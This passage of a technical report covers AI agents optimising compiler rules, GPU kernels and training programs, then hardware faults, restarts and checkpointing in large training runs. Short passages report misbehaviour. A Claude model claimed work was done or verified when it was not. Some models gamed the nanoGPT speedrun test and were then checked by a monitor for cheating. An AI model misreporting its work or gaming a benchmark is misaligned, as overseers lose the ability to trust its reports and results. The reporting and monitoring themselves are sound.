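The main test was inlining in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. When one function calls another, the compiler can replace the call with a copy of the called function's code. This removes the overhead of the call and often allows further simplification, but it can also make the program longer. Finding the best set of calls to inline is impractical for large programs, so compilers rely on rules that experts have refined for decades.

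In Magellan, a language model writes a rule but leaves its numerical thresholds open, and a conventional tuning program fills them in. Because the tuner can try many numbers for a rule that already works, the share of failed candidates fell from over 65 percent to 13 percent. On a Google search application, Magellan's 143-line rule produced a program 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's 2,115-line rule did. Magellan's rule may be shorter partly because it only had to make programs small.

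The new rule reduced program size by an average of 8.79 percent across more than ten production programs. Google's existing neural network for these decisions had achieved 8.52 percent, so the new rule made programs only about 0.3 percent smaller than the network did, although it is much easier to read and maintain.

Speed was harder to improve than size. Chen and colleagues used each candidate rule to build clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, and measured how fast the resulting compiler ran. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that inlined nothing and stopped improving at 2.4 percent slower than the standard rule. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same rule and still had not beaten the standard one after about a week. When it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, it ended with a rule 0.61 percent faster than the standard one.

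These programs run on ordinary processors. Accelerators would benefit more from better rules in XLA, where Magellan's results are preliminary. One rule chooses among equivalent versions of a calculation. It beat hand-designed rules by 7 percent, but that figure is based on an estimate, not on measured running time. Another rule decides how to split a model over many TPUs. After a week of search, it did about as well as the top entries in a public contest, but it was not yet part of XLA.

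### How KernelEvolve searches

Meta's problem, unlike Google's, is the number of kernels it needs. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the Meta team that built the system, reports more than 1,500 models for ranking advertisements alone. These models run on Nvidia and AMD chips and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, and a kernel written for one chip rarely runs well on another. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one kind of chip.

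KernelEvolve keeps its attempts in a tree, much as Kernel Forge does. In the paper's tests, it wrote ten independent drafts and then revised promising ones. A kernel's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled version, a tougher baseline than KernelBench's, and an incorrect kernel scores zero. For each revision, the system can build on the parent's history, compare the revision with others of the same parent, or ignore the history to escape a dead end. It also saves its searches, so a search for a similar operation months later can start from the best earlier kernel.

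The language model can draw on a knowledge base of more than 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of chip. One agent reads the test results and diagnoses what is slowing the kernel down, and a second agent looks up documents that fit the diagnosis. For example, if a kernel on an Nvidia chip is waiting for memory, the second agent fetches notes on that chip's memory hardware.

These documents matter most for MTIA, because public training data contains almost no code for it. Without them, language models wrote MTIA kernels as if for a GPU, and the kernels failed to compile or gave wrong answers. The documents also let the models use features that GPUs lack, such as circuits that look up the values of common functions in a table.

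The paper's most detailed example is a convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along the record of a user's past actions. On an Nvidia H100, PyTorch launches five kernels for it, three of which only rearrange data in memory. After 300 search steps, KernelEvolve produced a version that uses two kernels and runs 2.30 times as fast. Engineers already had a workaround, which treats the sequence as a flat image so that PyTorch can use a better-tuned library. Compared with that workaround, KernelEvolve's version was 1.62 times as fast on the H100, 4.71 times as fast on MTIA, where the libraries are less mature, and 1.06 times as fast on AMD's MI350.

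All these speedups are for the matrix sizes in Meta's production model. On a much larger size, the new kernel ran at half the speed of the workaround. Meta therefore uses generated kernels only for inputs on which they are faster, and the standard libraries for the rest.

Some kernels are valuable mainly because they let a whole model run on the accelerator, a benefit that speedup figures don't measure. Meta's ads models prepare their input with more than 200 kinds of operation, and if a chip lacks a kernel for one of them, separate CPU servers have to do that work. For one model on MTIA, using those servers meant that the slowest 1 percent of requests took at least 97 milliseconds instead of 61.

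### What KernelEvolve changed at Meta

On its engineering blog, Meta reports that KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an ads model, by over 60 percent on Nvidia GPUs, which means the same chips can serve more requests in a given time. On MTIA, it raised the training throughput of an ads model by over 25 percent. The Andromeda result is more impressive because the model already used PyTorch's compiler and Nvidia's libraries. Meta doesn't describe the baseline for the MTIA result, but kernels for a young chip have usually had less tuning, so there was probably more room for improvement.

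Amdahl's law also sets a minimum on the share of Andromeda's chip time that the replaced kernels took. If the same chips serve 60 percent more requests, each request takes 37.5 percent less chip time. The old kernels must therefore have taken at least 37.5 percent of the time, even if the new ones were infinitely fast. If the new ones were twice as fast, the old kernels took 75 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that transformers have much less room for such gains.

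Zhang and colleagues at Meta and AMD, who moved Meta's recommendation models to AMD chips, added AMD-specific advice to KernelEvolve and traced one kernel's effect on training. The backward pass of an attention kernel took 32 milliseconds, twice as long as on a comparable Nvidia chip. Profiling showed that most of this time went to atomic additions, in which many threads add to the same number in memory and have to take turns. These are slow on AMD's MI350X because it consists of eight smaller chips that must coordinate. The agent rewrote the kernel to keep running totals in registers and write each total to memory once.

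The kernel's time fell to 14 milliseconds, and training throughput rose by 25 percent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 36 percent of the training time. The gain was this large partly because the original kernel was poorly suited to AMD's chip. Zhang and colleagues tried the same workflow on dozens of production kernels, and it succeeded on over 80 percent of them.

### From one kernel to a whole fleet

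The table converts each production result to the share of machine time saved on the work the change affects. Google and Meta made the measurements themselves.

| Change | Baseline | Work affected | Time saved on that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's Borg rule | Previous production rule | Google's whole fleet | 0.7% |
| AlphaEvolve's block-size rule | Experts' rule | Gemini training | 1% |
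| KernelEvolve on Nvidia GPUs | PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries | Serving one ads model | over 37% |
| KernelEvolve on MTIA | Not stated | Training one ads model | over 20% |
| Attention kernel on AMD GPUs | Original kernel, badly suited to the chip | Training one recommendation model | 20% |

The effect on a whole fleet also depends on how much of the fleet runs the improved program:

fleet time saved = program's share of fleet time × kernel's share of program time × share of kernel time saved

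For Andromeda, the last two terms multiply to 37.5 percent. Meta has not published Andromeda's share of its fleet, but if it were 2 percent, the kernels would free 0.75 percent of the fleet, about as much as the Borg rule frees at Google.

A gain can shrink further because chips often calculate while they exchange data. Zhang and colleagues found two models for which communication took longer on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's, but this didn't slow training because the communication overlapped with calculation. Likewise, a faster calculation kernel saves no time if the chip still has to wait for the network.

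The total saving from small speedups across many kernels is also smaller than the best individual speedup. Zhang and colleagues tuned how PyTorch's compiler generates kernels for AMD chips. In DenseNet-121, an image model, three categories of kernel became 3.5, 6.9 and 9.2 percent faster, but total kernel time fell by only 4.2 percent.

Research and development jobs are harder to speed up than a finished model because researchers train many trial versions, and Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to tune kernels for each one. AlphaEvolve's block-size rule partly avoids this problem because it sets the block size for each new matrix shape a researcher tries.

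## Can AI agents speed up whole training programs?

An agent can test a new kernel on one chip in seconds. But a training program that spreads a model over thousands of chips involves many more choices, and the best option for each depends on the others.

### What engineers choose before a large run

To split the model, engineers first choose how many chips share each layer, how many stages the pipeline has, and how many copies of the model work on different text. The product of these three numbers must equal the number of chips. Beam's 6,144 GPUs could form 96 copies of the model, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips. There are 234 ways to divide 6,144 chips this way, including layouts that leave out one or two of the methods. That count doesn't include the choices for how to spread out the experts.

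The batch layout depends on how the chips are split between pipeline stages and model copies. Suppose each step uses 6,144 text sequences. Each of the 96 copies gets 64 sequences, divided into 16 pieces of four. In the simplest schedule, each of a copy's 8 pipeline stages works during 16 of every 23 time slots, or 70 percent. Halving the pipeline to 4 stages and doubling the copies to 192 would reduce the idle time only slightly. Each copy would have 8 pieces, and its stages would work during 8 of 11 slots, or 73 percent. The change would also double the memory each chip needs for parameters, because half as many chips would hold each copy.

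Engineers also decide whether to overlap communication with arithmetic. With the slowdown that Nvidia's engineers saw, overlapping makes matrix multiplication take about 1.25 times as long. If a step consisted only of matrix multiplication and waiting, overlapping would shorten it only if the chips had been waiting for more than a fifth of the step.

Recomputing activations involves a similar tradeoff. It saves memory but slows training, so it is worthwhile only if the freed memory allows a change that saves more time, such as using larger pieces or fewer chips per copy of the model.

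With four piece sizes, three recomputation settings and overlap on or off, the 234 splits become 5,616 candidates. If one test on all 6,144 GPUs took half an hour, including start-up, it would use 3,072 GPU-hours. Testing every candidate would take 17 million GPU-hours, more than five times as much as Beam's whole pretraining.

Engineers can reject most candidate configurations without running them, because they need too much memory or send activations over slow links. They can rank the rest with a cost model and try the best few on a small part of the cluster. But small tests miss some of the problems of large runs. ByteDance's MFU fell as its engineers added GPUs, and memory spikes in a small minority of steps crashed Zhai and colleagues' run.

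This makes layouts much harder for an agent to search than kernels. A half-hour test on Beam's cluster would use as much chip time as 184,000 one-minute kernel tests. An agent could instead write a general rule for choosing layouts, as Google's Magellan did for TPUs. It could also reject layouts by calculation and test only a few, as engineers do. The clearest measurements of agents on whole training programs, however, come from programs small enough to test in full.

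### Anthropic's fixed test

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model on a CPU, and tells the new model to make the code as fast as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks, so the gains should come mainly from doing the same training faster. The agent's score is the original code's running time divided by the running time of the fastest version that passed every check, averaged over many attempts.

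Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

In June 2026 Anthropic found a flaw in the test. The attempts had run on virtual machines with different types of processor, so each score depended partly on which type the attempt got. The company held the processor type constant and reran the test on its recent models.

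| Model | Speedup first published | Speedup on a fixed processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6 |

Mythos Preview has three published scores: 42 in its system card (the report Anthropic publishes with each model), 52 in the essay and 61 in the repeat. The essay doesn't explain the difference. The trend is about the same whichever figures one uses, since Mythos Preview's speedup was always 14 to 17 times Opus 4's.

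Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7 because it usually judged its result good enough after one round of further optimization and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. A low score can therefore reflect how long a model keeps trying as well as what it can do.

A real training run couldn't speed up by anything like 52 times. Beam ran at 21 percent of its chips' peak, so even perfect code could make it only 4.8 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and recommends using the test to compare models with one another and with people. The human comparison is limited too, because it covers only the first four to eight hours of work and doesn't show what an expert would reach in a month.

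By July 2026, scores on the test may have been nearing the highest achievable. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.5, almost the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also introduced a harder version, which starts from code that is already optimized. On that version, Opus 5 averaged 14.2 times the starting speed and Mythos 5 averaged 8.4. The starting code must have been far from the processor's limit to allow such speedups, so the harder version probably still leaves more room for improvement than a well-run training program does.

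The test belongs to a set that Anthropic used to check whether a model might be able to automate AI research, since a model that failed the tests clearly couldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that the model only just reached the set's thresholds. Mythos 5 exceeded the top human level on all but one of the tests, and Anthropic no longer relies on them for that judgment.

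### Fewer steps or faster steps

A program can finish training sooner in two ways:

training time = number of steps × time per step

Systems work, such as faster kernels, better layouts and less waiting, shortens each step and raises MFU. A better learning algorithm reaches the same quality in fewer steps, but this gain doesn't show up in MFU. Engineers can check a systems change by comparing the new program's numerical results with the old one's, but to check a change to the learning algorithm they have to train the model again and see how good it is, and the result varies from run to run. Some choices, including the batch size and the number format, affect both the number of steps and the time each one takes.

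The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, rewards both systems work and changes that reduce the number of training steps. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its loss, a measure of prediction error, falls to 3.28 on text it has not trained on. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One record came mostly from switching to a newly released attention function in PyTorch, which made training 30 percent faster. Another introduced the Muon optimizer, which reduces the number of steps. People set nearly all of the records, and as of April 2026, four in the official history belonged to AI agents.

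A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of time, so a faster kernel doesn't improve the score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents based on 18 models worked on this version in August 2026 or shortly before. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs, no internet access and a starting program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result was 2,600 steps. For most models, Prime Intellect launched at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. The table shows some of the results.

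| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

No agent beat the human record. Fable 5 used 17 percent fewer steps than the starting program, but the time saved also depends on how long each step takes. If its changes made each step 10 percent slower, the run would be only 9 percent shorter.

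Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, so small differences between models mean little. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, and its final lead is partly because it worked for three times as many days. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be noise.

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled methods already in the research literature. The stronger models ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker ones gave up on an idea after a single run, or concluded that it was bad when their own bug had caused a crash. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change this way. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retested old ideas whenever the rest of the program changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together. One late retest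 saved 31 steps.

To stop agents from setting records by luck, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight training runs beat a threshold slightly stricter than the target. A lucky recipe would pass about once in a thousand tries. In earlier experiments, some models had exploited the test by adjusting how many samples they used. An independent monitor checked the new runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

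Other groups have run smaller versions. According to Prime Intellect, the company Intology tested agents for about 2.7 days on eight H100s and found that they recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress. The evaluation organization METR capped each of its six agents at five days and $10,000 and compared their costs with those of humans. The tests differ in their starting points, rules and models, so Intology's result doesn't contradict Fable 5's 82 percent.

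### From eight chips to ten thousand

The objection to all this evidence is that small programs leave out most of what makes large runs slow. Anthropic's test runs on a CPU, with no network of accelerators to wait for. The nanoGPT model needs only about 2 gigabytes of memory during training, at the 16 bytes per parameter that Kim and colleagues counted. Every GPU can hold a full copy, so an agent never has to choose between pipeline and tensor parallelism or balance experts across chips.

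Testing on eight GPUs also takes far less compute than testing on a cluster like Beam's. Fable 5's entire search took about 1,700 GPU-hours on its eight GPUs, and one half-hour test on all of Beam's GPUs would use almost twice that. An agent that improves a program by trying hundreds of variants would have to work very differently on a cluster that size.

Another problem with changes to the learning algorithm is that an optimizer setting that suits a model with 124 million parameters may not suit one with 500 billion. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods its agents found would work at scale. Some ideas do carry over. The Muon optimizer was first used in a speedrun record, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, later used it. But a person contributed Muon, one of the most original ideas in the contest's history, and the agents found no fundamentally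 new method.

Agents' reports of their own work may also be unreliable. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 by its staff and found 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, the model claimed to have verified a rebuilt reporting program "end-to-end" without running it, and the program failed as soon as the user tried it. A benchmark's harness catches such claims automatically, but on a large cluster a false claim could waste thousands of GPU-hours before anyone noticed. Checking that a changed run still trains the model correctly is itself hard.

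Human engineers can't test freely at full scale either, which weakens the objection somewhat. They also calculate, try things on a few chips and hope the result holds. AlphaEvolve found its block-size rule in small tests, and the rule still sped up Gemini's full training run, although it saved a far smaller share of time on the whole run than on the one kernel.

The small tests are therefore good evidence that agents can do the everyday work of rewriting and timing code, often much faster than people, but poor evidence of how much a large run would gain. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggests this limit. It describes the model as still far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, although its predecessors had long passed the human threshold on the training test. The most direct way to answer the objection would be to compare the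 MFU of a large run before and after agents worked on it, with the same model and chips.

### Who may use the models for this work

Anthropic considered its models useful enough for building large training systems that it restricted this use. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. According to the system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company had limited the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines, building distributed training infrastructure and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

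The most disputed part was that users couldn't see the restriction. When Fable 5 refused a dangerous biology or cybersecurity request, it openly passed the user to a weaker model. It still answered requests about frontier training, but less effectively and without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics replied that a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't. An engineer who got a poor layout for a training run couldn't have known whether it was a mistake or a result of the restriction.

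Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to the policy's direction. In a post that Fortune quotes, he proposed reversing it, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would have access. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing, which assumes that no one else could use the model to overtake the leader.

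Within days of the release, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction and apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped the restriction altogether. According to the changelog of the revised system card, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a safeguard that passes these requests to an Opus model.

At the time, that meant Opus 4.8, which scored less than half of what Mythos 5 did on Anthropic's training test. In July, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on that test and beat it on the harder version. If the safeguard now passes requests to Opus 5, users may lose little on work of this kind. The restriction also still allowed plenty of training research, since Prime Intellect got its best speedrun result with Fable 5 two months after the change.

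## How much computing time is lost to hardware faults and restarts?

Faster kernels and better layouts help only while a run is going. Beam's pretraining stopped and recovered 103 times in 21.9 days, and only 77 percent of that time went into training steps that counted. Broken hardware and restarting the run on 6,144 GPUs both contributed to the loss.

### Why one failed chip stops the run

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips finish each step together, so when one fails, the others soon get stuck in a collective communication. They can't simply continue without it, because communication libraries usually fix the list of participants when the job starts (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). If engineers have split the model across chips, the failed chip also held parameters that its neighbors lack.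 The usual response is to stop every process, replace the broken machine and restart the job from the last checkpoint.

The more chips a run uses, the sooner one of them fails. In a cluster of identical parts, the average time between failures is the average for one part divided by the number of parts, as *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), each network link lasts five years on average, so with 100,000 GPUs the first link would probably fail within half an hour.

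Published runs suggest that large training jobs are interrupted roughly once per 3 to 10 years of GPU time (GPU-years), counting all kinds of failure. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is one every three hours, or one per 5.8 GPU-years. A later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one per 9.5 GPU-years if each server has eight GPUs. Beam had one per 3.3 GPU-years. It ran on newer chips, which may explain part of the difference, and Reflection AI found that the failure rate depended more on the cluster than on its own software. At 3 to 10 GPU-years per interruption, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 16 to 53 minutes.

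Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23 percent. The breakdown is different across a company's full mix of jobs. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. Most of those jobs must have been small.

| Incident at ByteDance | Share |
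|---|---|
| CUDA error (a program on the GPU failed) | 36.1% |
| Engineers stopped the job to change code or data | 17.3% |
| CPU overloaded | 11.0% |
| CPU out of memory | 10.1% |
| Job hung without an error | 9.9% |
| Disk and storage problems | 9.2% |
| Network errors | 2.9% |
| MFU fell, or the numbers became invalid | 1.1% |
| Other | 2.5% |

A bug in a new kernel, whether a person or an AI wrote it, can cause the same kind of crash as a faulty memory chip. In one month, ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 crashes caused by illegal memory access. Engineers traced 21 of them to infrastructure, which includes faulty memory chips, and 41 to their own code, which includes kernels that mishandle texts of varying length.

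### What happens during a restart

Recovery can't begin until the failure is detected. ByteDance takes about a minute to detect a crash that produces an error message. A hang produces no message, and communication software often waits ten minutes or more before timing out. During Beam's training, a bug in Nvidia's communication library hid network card failures, so the job hung until a PyTorch timer killed it.

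After a failure, a person or program has to find the faulty machine, or the job may fail on it again. ByteDance took 2 to 15 minutes to do this after a clear error, and more than an hour and a half in one case when a job hung. Meta has a tool that searches for the faulty machine automatically.

When a machine fails, the scheduler has to supply a replacement. If a job releases all its GPUs and requests them again, this can take five minutes at Meta's scale, so companies keep spare machines ready. ByteDance estimates from past failures how many machines might break at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that meant four spares.

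All the chips must also reconnect to one another. With Meta's own version of Nvidia's library, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The chips also load the checkpoint, which can take much longer. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes on a Korean cluster with 504 GPUs. The storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed, partly because so many requests were queued.

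The first step after a restart is slow because the machines are still compiling kernels and loading data. At Meta it can take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step. The run also has to repeat the steps completed since the last checkpoint.

Beam's median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, clearing the old job and getting machines, and 4.2 minutes starting the training program. The run typically returned to 90 percent of its normal MFU 34 minutes after that step and to 95 percent 50 minutes after it, so the whole recovery took about an hour. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching full speed.

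### How often to save

Engineers can calculate the best interval between checkpoints. Let C be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves, M the mean time between failures, and R the restart time. If training pauses during each save, then roughly

share of time lost = C/T + T/(2M) + R/M

The C/T term is the share of time spent saving. The T/(2M) term is the share spent repeating steps, since a failure happens on average halfway between two saves. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds for any statistical pattern of failures. The R/M term is the share spent restarting, which doesn't depend on T.

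A longer interval lowers the cost of saving and raises the cost of repeated steps. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives T = √(2CM)

At this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work take the same amount of time, and the total fraction of time lost is √(2C/M) + R/M. The formula comes from a 1974 paper by Young, and Daly later refined it to account for recovery time.

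Suppose a run fails every 3 hours, a save takes 1 minute and a restart takes 10. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes 1/19 of the time, or 5.3 percent. Repeating lost steps takes another 5.3 percent and restarts take 10/180, or 5.6 percent, so the run loses about 16 percent of its time. Cutting the restart to 1 minute reduces the loss to about 11 percent. A more exact formula in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) gives 20.5 minutes, which barely changes the loss.

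If the cluster doubles in size and failures come every 90 minutes, 10-minute restarts take up 11 percent of computing time, twice as much as before. The share lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work rises only by a factor of √2, so restarts account for more of the lost time as clusters grow.

A checkpoint interval somewhat off the formula's optimum wastes little extra time. Lablup's cluster failed about every 56 hours, and a save took an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes for most of the run, which lost 2.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent at the best interval. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost 0.98 hours of work on average, close to the expected 1.1 hours, or half an interval. Downtime probably wasted more time than the checkpoint interval did. When people restarted the job by hand, the median downtime was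 3.3 hours, about 6 percent of the time between failures, because nobody was available on some nights and weekends. In the four cases where an automatic retry worked, the median was 1.9 hours.

Saving can now pause a run for much less than a minute. ByteDance's system copies the run's state to ordinary memory while the GPUs calculate, and sends a second copy to another machine when the network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, it saved at every step, paused training for 0.02 seconds each time and reduced MFU by less than 1 percent. In the example with a failure every 3 hours, even a 1-second save would cut the time lost to saving and repeated work to 1.4 percent. A 10-minute restart after each failure would bring the total loss to 7 percent, four fifths of it from restarting.

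### What large runs have lost

Companies report goodput under several names, such as effective training time, and don't all count the same things. The table gives the published figures.

| Run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Meta, 54 days | 16,384 | over 90% |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Beam pretraining, 21.9 days | 6,144 | 77.0% |
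| Beam, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | 92.3% |

ByteDance reached 97 percent productive training time by making restarts short and routine. Its software removes a machine as soon as a check clearly points to it. After a hang, it removes a group of suspect machines, often eight when only one or two are at fault. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing machines in response to live checks fixed 33 percent of failures, retrying fixed 23 percent, and going back to an older version of the code fixed 9 percent. Engineers also save less urgent code changes for the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. On 16,384 GPUs, changing the code without rebuilding the job took 65 seconds, while requeuing the job took 768. These updates raised the model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of two long runs by factors of 1.25 and 1.58 over the course of training.

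Excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, Beam's goodput was about 83 percent over the remaining 20.2 days. If each of the 103 restarts had taken the median time, they would total only about 17 hours, or 3 percent of the run. Most of the remaining loss must have come from repeated steps and a few long outages. Several power failures took down the entire fleet.

Goodput also excludes the effect of the slow hour after each restart, which lowered Beam's average MFU from 21 to 18 percent and so reduced the run's output by about another seventh. Together, failures and restarts reduced output by about 28 percent from what the run could have done in those 20.2 days.

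Before the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection AI relaunched the run with several fixes, including better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and better detection of hardware faults. Goodput rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent. The fixes may account for only part of the rise. If all 1.7 days of other work came before the relaunch, that work would explain about two fifths of it, and 3.4 days is short enough that chance differences in power failures could also have affected the result.

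### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without raising an error (*TrainSDC*, 2026). The paper cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks.

Collective communication makes the problem worse because one bad number in a single chip's gradients can reach every copy of the model through the all-reduce, and nothing in the total shows where it came from. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) simulated intermittent faults while training three small models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They report that some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the model, others caused brief jumps in the training loss, and some left the parameters permanently different from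 those of a healthy run. Repeating the latest step whenever the numbers looked suspicious largely prevented the damage.

At Meta, invalid numbers and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job, or 5.5 percent of the total. All 37 came from seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million, and engineers worked out which machine had stored them. Meta now also runs the same short training job repeatedly on individual servers, with all randomness removed, and looks for servers whose results differ.

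ByteDance found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of these faults. When other tests don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance's software replays a smaller version of the training job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The software first tests six groups of neighbors (0–3, 4–7 and so on), then six groups made by taking every sixth machine (0, 6, 12, 18 and so on). If the group 12–15 fails in the first round and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. This works only if the fault recurs during the replay. On average, ByteDance took 71 minutes to resolve an incident with invalid numbers and 1.5 minutes to resolve a CUDA error.

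Slow detection also makes the checkpoint formula less reliable, because any checkpoint saved between the fault and its discovery may contain the damage. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when errors take very long to detect, the best checkpoint interval is at least as long as the detection time.

### Recovery without a full restart

Reinforcement learning already allows a simple kind of partial recovery. In Beam's largest such run, when a group of GPUs generating text failed, the software could replace it while training continued. Only about 16 percent of failures hit the training program and forced a full restart. The system resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures without human help.

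Meta applies a similar idea to pretraining. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each training a full copy of the model on different text. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. Nvidia's library can't drop a member from a running group, so the engineers wrote their own all-reduce, in which the CPUs manage the connections and the GPUs move the data. It runs about as fast as Nvidia's.

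A repaired group rejoins by copying the model's latest state from one of the other groups while those groups train on the next batch. At the end of the step, it contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce and receives the same total as the others. All 12 groups then make the same update and end up with identical models.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at this scale a failure comes every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes 10. An ordinary run would therefore train for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent of the time, before counting any repeated steps. In their system, training stops completely for only 3 minutes, and 11 of the 12 groups work for the other 7:

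(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 percent

This is partly a projection. In the one full-scale test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when the engineers shut down a group and for another 100 seconds when the group returned. The same calculation with those delays gives 72 percent. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the delay to a bug and a power-smoothing feature, but had not yet repeated the test with their fixes. The failure rate is also uncertain. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and an ordinary run would reach 80 percent and the new system 93 percent.

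Training with a group missing could also harm the model, since each step then uses less text. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, with models that had 3 billion active parameters. The loss fluctuated for a while, but they saw no lasting difference, even with three groups missing at once. They ran the full-scale test only briefly, so they had to assume that the result holds at that scale.

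Two other systems shorten the restart itself. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) handles failures in which a training process crashes but its GPU still works. A separate program keeps the model's state in memory, and a second training process waits on the same GPU, ready to take over. On 64 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes, Leto cut recovery time from 88 to 16 seconds and raised useful time from 80.5 to 94.2 percent. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs where all failures were of this kind, useful time was 95 to 96 percent, compared with 83 to 85 percent for the best existing method. When no failures were of this kind, Leto did slightly worse than the existing method. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 23 percent of failures. If Leto could handle that share, the simulation implies a gain of only one or two percentage points.

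Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a larger speedup in *FFTrainer*. Their system saves the training state at every step over idle network links, storing only data that no other GPU has, and replaces most of the communication setup with a simpler version. On 128 consumer GPUs, recovery time fell from 994 seconds to 29. However, 813 of the original seconds went to creating software containers and installing programs, which a company with spare machines on standby would already have done. The time for reconnecting the GPUs and loading the model fell from 166 seconds to 16, which is a better measure of the new ideas.

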